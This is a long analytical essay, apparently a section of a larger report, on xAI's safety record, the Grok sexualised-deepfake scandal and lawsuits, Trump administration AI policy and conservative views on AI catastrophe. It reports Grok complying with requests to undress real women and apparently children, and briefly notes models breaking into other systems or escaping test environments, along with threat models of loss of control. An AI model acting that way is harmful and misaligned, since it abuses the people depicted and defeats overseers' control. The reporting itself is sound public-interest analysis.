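| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

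xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), now ranked above it, while DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) were below.

The reviewers credited xAI with some useful analysis of threats and with publishing some of its system prompts. They criticized "gaping holes" in its testing, including the lack of data on AI research. They found no procedure linking a breached limit to a release decision, which made the limits "effectively non-binding". They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One reviewer noted the gap between what Musk says and what his company says and does.

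xAI got the F for current harms largely because of sexualised images, which are a different kind of safety problem from the one Musk warns about. Leaving that category out would lift xAI to fifth on the letter grades alone, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud and still far behind Meta. The scandal therefore explains much of xAI's fall, but not how far it trails the leaders.

The index may underrate xAI because it depends on public evidence. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire this time, so the reviewers could not always tell whether a safeguard was missing or just undisclosed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. But Musk has been warning the public for longer than the leaders of those companies, and he made safety a larger part of his reason for founding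 his own laboratory than they did, except perhaps at Anthropic, which was founded before xAI.

### Who was in charge of safety?

In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety team had recently left, including its head of product safety. The next month one former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI", and another said that Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged because "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". Both were anonymous, and people who have just left a company often have grievances.

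Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at his companies. He argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without having separate safety teams. The argument has some force against a department that exists only to reassure outsiders. But SpaceX engineers learn quickly that a rocket design is bad when the rocket explodes. There would be no such signal if a chatbot helped someone culture a virus, so somebody has to look for the fault and have the power to delay a release.

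In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership post, claims that the company fired him for warning about AI's risks to humanity. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's directions. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety. xAI did not immediately comment, and no court has tested his claims.

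If Kim is right, Musk's concern was genuine but did not reach the people building Grok. Musk would not be a hypocrite, but he would still be responsible, because he ran the company and had shown that he could change a single Grok answer overnight. Ba left in February 2026, and four months later the index's reviewers still saw no sign of a substantial safety team.

### Undressing strangers

In December 2025, xAI let all users create and edit images with Grok. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a transparent bikini. Grok often complied, and the edited picture appeared publicly under her post.

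The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. His statement covered only naked images, and a sexualised image need not be a naked one, so the two statements could both be true.

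Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and other governments opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation to paying users. Then, on 14 January, it stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Delouya reported in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. Ashley St. Clair, who has a son with Musk, was suing the company over explicit images of her that she said Grok had made.

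California's attorney general gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote jointly to xAI to demand that it remove such images, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their pictures. Concern about this kind of safety crossed party lines. The list in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* includes the Republican attorneys general of Utah, Idaho, Kansas, Oklahoma and Wyoming.

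The lawsuits followed more slowly. Baltimore sued in March, and its lawyers called it the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*). A federal suit in August made the graver allegation that xAI had trained Grok on real child abuse material (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material*). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November.

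New Mexico went further on 1 December by suing Musk personally, along with his companies. In an 83-page complaint, the state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including children, without their consent, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). It also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement doesn't date the warnings, which matters because a warning before the launch would be far more damaging than one after it. The state wants the defendants to pay $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law and hand back a share of the profits. No court has ruled on these claims.

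xAI, which SpaceX has since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. In the statement that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, it calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that people broke its rules and worked hard to get round its safeguards, which it then promptly tightened. In July it had sued one user whom it accused of turning ordinary photographs into abuse material, one of the first such suits by an AI company, as Maruf reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

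Users who made such pictures are to blame, but many of them could do so with a one-line public request.

### Did the anti-censorship brand do it?

xAI sold Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer what others refused. In its suit against Colorado it described Grok as answering to evidence and reason alone, "without regard to political correctness", as Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* quotes. When British ministers talked of blocking X over the images, Musk said that they wanted "any excuse for censorship". It is tempting to conclude that a company which talks like this can't bring itself to install ordinary safeguards. But a slogan and a scandal can coincide without one causing the other.

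Some of the evidence shows that Grok's looseness was a product feature with known risks. Virginia's complaint quotes xAI's own published prompts, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Someone at xAI weighed needless refusals against sexual pictures of children and wrote an instruction that reduced the refusals, though there is an innocent reading, since adults call one another girls and a filter that blocked the word would be absurd. Before its share sale, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes raised its legal and regulatory risks, and it set aside about $530 million for probable legal losses, partly over sexualised images (Particle.news, *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*). Grok's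 "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025 had also followed instructions to be less afraid of giving offence.

CNN reported in January that Musk had long been unhappy about Grok refusing too much, and the former employee's remark about safety and censorship is consistent with that. Virginia's attorney general, a Democrat, makes the strongest claim, alleging that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". But his complaint also gives a simpler motive, that xAI was behind its rivals and wanted users.

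Haste and lack of interest can explain much of xAI's weak safety practice without any ideology. DeepSeek and Mistral scored even lower than xAI on the safety index, and neither built its brand on opposing censorship. The anti-censorship explanation also fits some of xAI's failures much better than others. A company that confuses safeguards with censorship should be weakest where a safeguard looks like a limit on expression, and xAI did filter questions about pathogens months before it stopped Grok from undressing strangers in images. But xAI also lacks an outside audit, a named official with power to stop a release, and a limit on automated AI research. None of these could be mistaken for censorship, so the likelier reason xAI lacks them is that it is hurrying to catch up.

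xAI's brand did not entirely prevent restrictions, even on the images. The company imposed the restriction on X four days after Musk complained about censorship, once governments had begun to act. Truth-seeking did not require the delay, because a fake photograph of a real woman undressed is a false statement about her, and a company devoted to truth could have refused on principle to make one.

The lawsuits may produce better evidence, because the states can demand xAI's internal messages. If employees proposed blocking such pictures before December 2025 and managers refused because it would be "woke" or censorious, that would be strong evidence that the campaign against "woke AI" weakened xAI's safeguards. Messages from managers that discussed only deadlines and user numbers would suggest that the slogan was mostly marketing.

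## Which parts of Musk's position did the Trump administration adopt?

Vice President JD Vance explained the new Trump administration's view of AI to other governments at the Paris summit for which xAI had drafted its safety framework. He spoke on 11 February 2025, the day after xAI published the draft. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said his subject was AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been the theme of the first such summit in 2023.

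Over the next 19 months the administration turned Musk's complaint about woke AI into a rule for government purchasing. Until September 2026 it mostly treated warnings like his about catastrophe as an obstacle to growth. That month it accepted voluntary and rather weak safeguards.

### "Hand-wringing about safety"

In Paris, Vance promised that American AI would remain the best in the world and be free of "ideological bias", that the administration would not let regulation kill the industry, and that workers would share in the gains. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

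Vance did acknowledge some danger, saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also promised to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". That promise addressed foreign regimes using AI, whereas Musk also fears AI that nobody controls.

Vance's main argument against safety rules was that when a huge company asks for them, governments should ask whether they would help the public or the company. In his next sentence he complained of "ahistorical social agendas" in AI, such as image generators that made George Washington black and turned American soldiers of the First World War into women. He offered no argument to connect the two complaints, but a listener could easily have conflated them and concluded that the people who wanted safety rules were also responsible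 for those images.

A few minutes earlier, Vance had said that it is one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child online and "something quite different" to stop an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation. Someone who accepts this distinction, which the conflation blurs, could support rules against AI-assisted mass murder and oppose rules about opinions, as Musk had done six months earlier when he endorsed SB 1047.

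### An order against woke AI

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Axios (2025) reported that he signed it at an event hosted by the *All-In* podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, a technology group. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, co-hosts the podcast. Trump told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

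The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put accuracy first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
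- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can easily see them.

Musk had been calling for "truth-seeking" AI for two years, but he meant that truth should be an AI's ultimate goal, which he thinks would keep humanity alive. The federal principle is only a standard for answers to factual questions. An agency can check whether an answer is accurate without knowing the model's goals, and a model could meet the standard perfectly while having the kind of goals Musk fears. The order also treats truth and neutrality separately, while Musk tends to conflate them.

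Trump's order uses examples familiar from Musk's campaign. In one, an unnamed model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. In another, a model advised against misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Musk used that answer to explain how AI might come to exterminate people, but the order presents it as a case of ideology making AI unreliable. The order does use the phrase "existential threat", but for the danger that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) poses to "reliable AI".

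None of this proves that Musk influenced the order. The text doesn't mention him or name its drafters, and he and Trump had fallen out the month before and not yet reconciled. The Gemini pictures were also a common talking point on the right by then, as Vance's speech shows. The wording shows that the White House was using Musk's vocabulary, but not who introduced it.

### How a contract enforces truth

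In the order, Trump accepted that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, so he used the government's power as a customer instead. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed instructions on 11 December, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

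1. Before buying a model, an agency asks the seller for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of training and risks, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about answers that break the principles.
2. If the agency wants more reassurance, it can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of political bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one.
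3. The contract makes the principles a condition of eligibility and payment.
4. If the model breaks them and the seller refuses to correct it, the agency can cancel the contract. Under Trump's order, the seller then pays the cost of removing the system.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add this to their procedures. The instructions exempt national security systems but encourage officials to apply the principles there too. They expire after two years.

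The neutrality principle is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it forbids only deliberate bias. The first Grok's accidental lean to the left would have been acceptable. Trump's order also lets a company comply by disclosing its system prompt or other documents, so a chatbot with an openly declared slant might pass. This compromise is sensible because nobody knows how to build a model that everyone considers neutral.

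The truth principle has no such exception, but Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that sellers can evaluate their own models and that the instructions do not require independent tests. She also points out that model cards vary greatly in detail. Still, an order about wokeness now obliges sellers to give agencies these cards, which normally cover a model's risks and what the company has done about them. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card two weeks before Trump signed the order.

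The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, argued that the order would itself promote censorship. This argument has some merit. Officials who can cancel a contract because they dislike what a model presents as true have some influence over the model the public uses, since a company would rather not maintain separate versions for its largest customer and everyone else. Marc Andreessen had warned that any framework for restricting AI's output would attract people who wanted to widen it, and the order gave the right such a framework. Companies may disclose a slant instead of removing it, which reduces the danger if officials honour that option.

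### Forty-two cents an agency

In September 2025, two months after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply it to the federal government for $0.42 per agency, according to Hickok. OpenAI had a similar contract for $1, so the low price alone doesn't show favouritism. Grok is also available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million soldiers and civilian staff can use.

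Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and other campaign groups warned the budget office that buying Grok violated Trump's order. They cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of arguments used by Holocaust deniers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had told senators that selling the government a model that wasn't truth-seeking carried "pretty harsh" consequences. Hickok wrote that by late March 2026 the administration had imposed no such consequences and was still expanding its use of Grok.

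xAI could reply that it had corrected the worst answers, and the order does give companies a reasonable period to do so. Agencies' deadline for new procedures had also passed only two weeks before Hickok's article appeared. But Vought asked agencies to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", which could leave Grok's 2025 contract largely untouched until someone wants to extend it. Grok is the obvious test of whether the government will enforce "truth-seeking" against a product that nobody calls woke, and on Hickok's account it had not done so.

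### "Woke" at the Pentagon

The administration used the word "woke" much more broadly in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. When Anthropic refused to drop them, Trump called the company "woke" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

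The disagreement was over how the government could use Claude, not over Claude's opinions. A developer could refuse to let its model pick targets whatever the model's political views, and many conservatives dislike government surveillance. The two principles in Trump's order don't cover what a customer may do with a model. In December, Vought had even required every seller to provide an acceptable use policy, in which a developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses. Two months later, the administration was punishing a company over the contents of its policy.

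The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces fight and private suppliers don't, so commanders have good reason to refuse a tool whose maker can forbid a lawful operation. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell its product for a particular use, and that the government can buy from someone else. But the government could have done that without calling Anthropic a security risk or woke. The "woke" label turned a dispute about contract terms and military power into one about loyalty, in which Trump's supporters had already chosen a side.

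### The Hoax Buster

The administration took some action on the dangers of advanced AI. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, but on 2 June 2026 he signed one of his own. It set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He signed it without a public ceremony or a livestream, although the order against woke AI, which dealt with a much smaller danger, had been announced from a stage.

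On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump responded two days later in a series of posts. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the *All-In* podcast's conference, and assured the crowd over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

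Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump accused Democrats of stirring up that fear. The week before, Sacks and his fellow hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI. These accusations portray the people who warn about AI as an expert class trying to rob Trump of his boom, and they don't depend on those people being woke.

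One of Trump's arguments is also hard to reconcile with one of Vice President Vance's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance had told the Paris summit that leading companies ask for regulation because it helps them. The same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and entrench it. If Trump is right that regulation would ruin these companies, their chief executives were speaking against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take a warning more seriously.

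### The case against regulation

The administration has better arguments than these, and most of them have nothing to do with wokeness either.

The main one is China. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote, in a post quoted by Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, an authoritarian government may end up with the most powerful systems, and Vance had already accused such governments of using AI to watch and censor people. This is a strong objection to a pause by America alone. Amodei accepts a version of it, since he wants democracies to slow down only by as much as their lead allows. It is a weaker objection to audits and safety tests, which cost a company far less time than a pause. It also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the prize, which Musk doubts. (Trump claimed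 that China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy". On the same day, Scribner reports, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown too, and spoke of "fear-mongering".)

The administration also objected to the burden on small companies. Vance mentioned firms that had blocked European users because they couldn't afford to comply with the EU's privacy law. In a separate order against state AI laws, quoted in GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, the administration complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The costs are real, and a start-up with ten employees can't follow fifty sets of rules. But SB 1047 would not have affected most start-ups, and a single federal safety law would remove the patchwork as effectively as having no law. Some Republicans outside the White House have made similar points.

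Trump also argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". It does, and the threat of prosecution or a ruinous lawsuit makes companies more careful. However, most of this power applies after the damage is done. The government can punish a company whose chatbot helps to kill a hundred people, but it could not punish anyone after human extinction, which is why Musk told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that regulators had to act first.

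As proof of that power, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News reported that the government had by then temporarily banned one of the company's most advanced models. Trump's boast is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

### Why Amodei?

In the week after the hoax posts, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy and reported that a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House had written it. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do worry about the suffering of shrimp. The adviser named Amodei and his sister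 Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the network. Her husband once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and the adviser called these family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without linking any of them directly to Amodei, and mentioned the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Both Amodeis deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. The memo's main factual claim is correct, since the movement's donors did pay for much of the early research on AI risk. But donors' views on animal welfare don't affect whether an AI could escape from its makers, and by September several models had broken into other companies' systems.

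The memo's standard would also apply to Musk, who praised a book by one of the movement's founders, donated to the Future of Life Institute and chose Dan Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser. Yet Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism", even though, as Curi and Caputo point out, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had also called for slowing down.

Partisan politics best explains Musk's exemption. He had spent heavily to help elect Trump, while people around the president regard Anthropic as a refuge for Biden-era officials and "strange Californians". Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei made an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. With the midterm elections approaching, it was convenient to associate an unwelcome warning with a political opponent. Partisan politics doesn't explain as well why Altman and Hassabis were treated so leniently.

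Personality played some part. When Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with the president months earlier, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Altman, by contrast, saw Trump in Dallas the week before the hoax posts. But Musk had told Joe Rogan that a diversity-minded AI might execute them both, so strangeness alone can't have been disqualifying.

Commercial interests explain the anger better than they explain why it was directed at Anthropic. Share prices slipped on the morning of Trump's posts as investors considered how a slowdown would affect demand for chips and data centres, and Trump has tied his record to the AI boom. Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from an attack on the company shortly before it sold shares to the public. But Altman's and Musk's companies would also have had to slow down, so if the White House had been worried only about the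 boom, it would have had as much reason to attack them.

That leaves policy, where Amodei had gone further than the others. He had written 3,800 words in favour of slowing down, while Musk had added only three words. Altman agreed about pacing, but said the help he needed from the government was with international coordination. Anthropic had also supported California's SB 53 and refused the Pentagon's terms. So Amodei would probably have been the first target even if he had been a Republican. His politics made him an easier target, and let Trump's allies attack a warning that Musk shared without attacking Musk.

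### Four layers and no penalties

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement with industry leaders on how to control it. Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, along with the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

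| Layer | What each company promises | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
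| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Safety researchers had been describing these dangers for years, and the last had become hard to deny because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. By signing, Trump conceded in practice that there was something to guard against, despite what he had posted two weeks before.

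He conceded much less about regulation. The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that its measures might later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

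Like SB 1047, the accord includes an outside auditor, and it adds a board committee. It lacks the bill's enforcement by the attorney general, its fines and its legal ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and still meet every commitment due that day. The accord is much closer to the peer review among rival laboratories that Musk proposed in July 2026. The administration is therefore now close to Musk's position on catastrophic risk as well, but only after he weakened it.

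The administration now has an AI task force that can follow up on the promises. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in October. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of his deputies is Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, which fought SB 1047.

Musk's company has more to do to meet the December deadlines than most of the others. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute's safety index found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has until the end of the year to form one and to hire someone from outside to check its work.

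## Who else on the right fears AI catastrophe?

In the week Trump called fear of AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

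Others on the right also worry about AI, but not always about the catastrophe Musk fears. A Republican who worries about AI may be thinking of lost jobs, chatbots that flirt with children, or machines that nobody can switch off, and only the last is close to Musk's fear. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) divides conservatives into three camps and calls the most worried one the Skeptics, who tend to come from the religious and populist right. It lists their concerns as the displacement of workers, the power of a tiny elite, and the effects on families, children and local communities, but does not include extinction.

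### Populists

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the podcast *War Room*, has both kinds of fear. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and saying it could "crush the working class". After a conference in December 2025, he told Blaze Media that the right's quarrels over Israel were "all noise" compared with the fight over AI he expected in the midterms.

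In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Musk did not sign. The statement mentioned economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so signing it doesn't prove that someone fears extinction. But a ban on developing the technology goes well beyond protecting jobs.

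Bannon also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which again demanded a ban on superintelligence. According to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), the declaration came out of a meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel, and the organisers kept the guest list secret. The AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, and the Congress of Christian Leaders both supported the declaration.

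Then in May he and more than 60 other Trump allies wrote to the president to ask for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before release, as Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported. That is stricter than SB 1047, the bill Musk endorsed, which would have let companies do their own testing and release models without anyone's permission. The signatories included Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) presents her as one of the most prominent conservative critics of AI.

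Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is the most important populist critic in Congress. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The Energy Department sets up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems.
2. Developers give the programme information about a model before they deploy it.
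3. The programme tests models and collects data on how likely they are to cause "adverse AI incidents".

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) mentions loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries among the incidents the bill addresses. The libertarian magazine *Reason* adds threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. *Reason* also names xAI as one of the companies the bill would cover.

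The definition suits a coalition whose members fear different things. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the bill as a protection for national security, civil liberties and workers, without putting extinction first. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that does put extinction first, calls the bill "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks". It is hard to tell from this what Hawley's own priorities are. He wants the government to measure the chance of losing control of AI, which is more than most senators want, but he usually talks about big companies and the people they might hurt.

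### Religious conservatives

Evangelical leaders have been clearer about loss of control than one might expect from Nicastro's list. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors who had advised Trump, wrote him an open letter about AI. They welcomed tools that cure diseases, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That objection is close to what Musk had been saying since 2014, and it doesn't concern AI's manners or politics.

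Other religious conservatives care more about what AI does to people who use it. They worry that a child will confide in a chatbot instead of a parent, or that a machine's imitation of a soul will degrade the real thing. These worries can lead to age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping its makers' control. But they also make people willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe. *War Room* has interviewed Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, whose atheist, heavily Californian circle has little in common with Bannon's audience.

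### The states and the 99 to 1 vote

The largest conservative revolt over AI was about who may regulate it. After the House put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the ban so that states that ignored it would risk losing federal broadband money. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* noted that the prospect of a decade without regulation was making "even the right" nervous. Seventeen Republican governors objected in a joint letter. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill but later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

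Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying it would not protect children, musicians or conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the ban.

The margin overstates Republican opposition to the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the compromise had collapsed. The senators' reasons had more to do with children, copyright and states' rights than with catastrophe. Only Tillis voted to keep the ban, and he was also one of the Republicans who contradicted Trump in September 2026 by insisting that AI's dangers were real. So the vote is good evidence that Republicans won't let technology companies do as they please, but weak evidence of how many of them fear losing control of AI.

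When the White House looked for other ways to block state AI laws, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech". He wanted states to control, among other things, predatory apps aimed at children, intellectual property violations, and data centres' use of power and water. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, asked instead for a federal order built around "human flourishing". Neither governor bases his case on extinction, and Cox too talks mostly about children and families.

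Republican legislators in Utah came closer to Musk's concern in early 2026, when they drafted a bill to make the largest AI developers publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. The White House opposed it in a letter, and the bill died. Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator in Ohio, then collected signatures from dozens of Republicans for a protest to the administration. He told *The New York Times* that Washington was not even trying to legislate, "as if they don't want Big Tech to be inconvenienced", and that he found this deeply offensive.

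### Bioweapons, China and the kill switch

National security conservatives mostly fear what people will do with AI, including killing on a catastrophic scale. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight of frontier models to keep them from helping anyone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or mount cyberattacks. Bannon and Kremer used the same reasoning in their letter two years later, comparing AI to nuclear systems and aviation and warning that models could soon help with "designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets".

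But national security is also the usual Republican argument against slowing down. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of the companies in September 2026, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The headline of Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) carried a similar warning, that China would "eat our lunch". Tillis took a middle position. He told Roll Call that the industry should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, and that Congress might then turn some of them into law.

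John Kennedy of Louisiana is the Republican senator who sounds most like Musk. He told MS NOW about "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems might become "an independent species that don't necessarily reflect human values" and stop working for people. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in America to build in a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would operate. He said that a model that can improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control.

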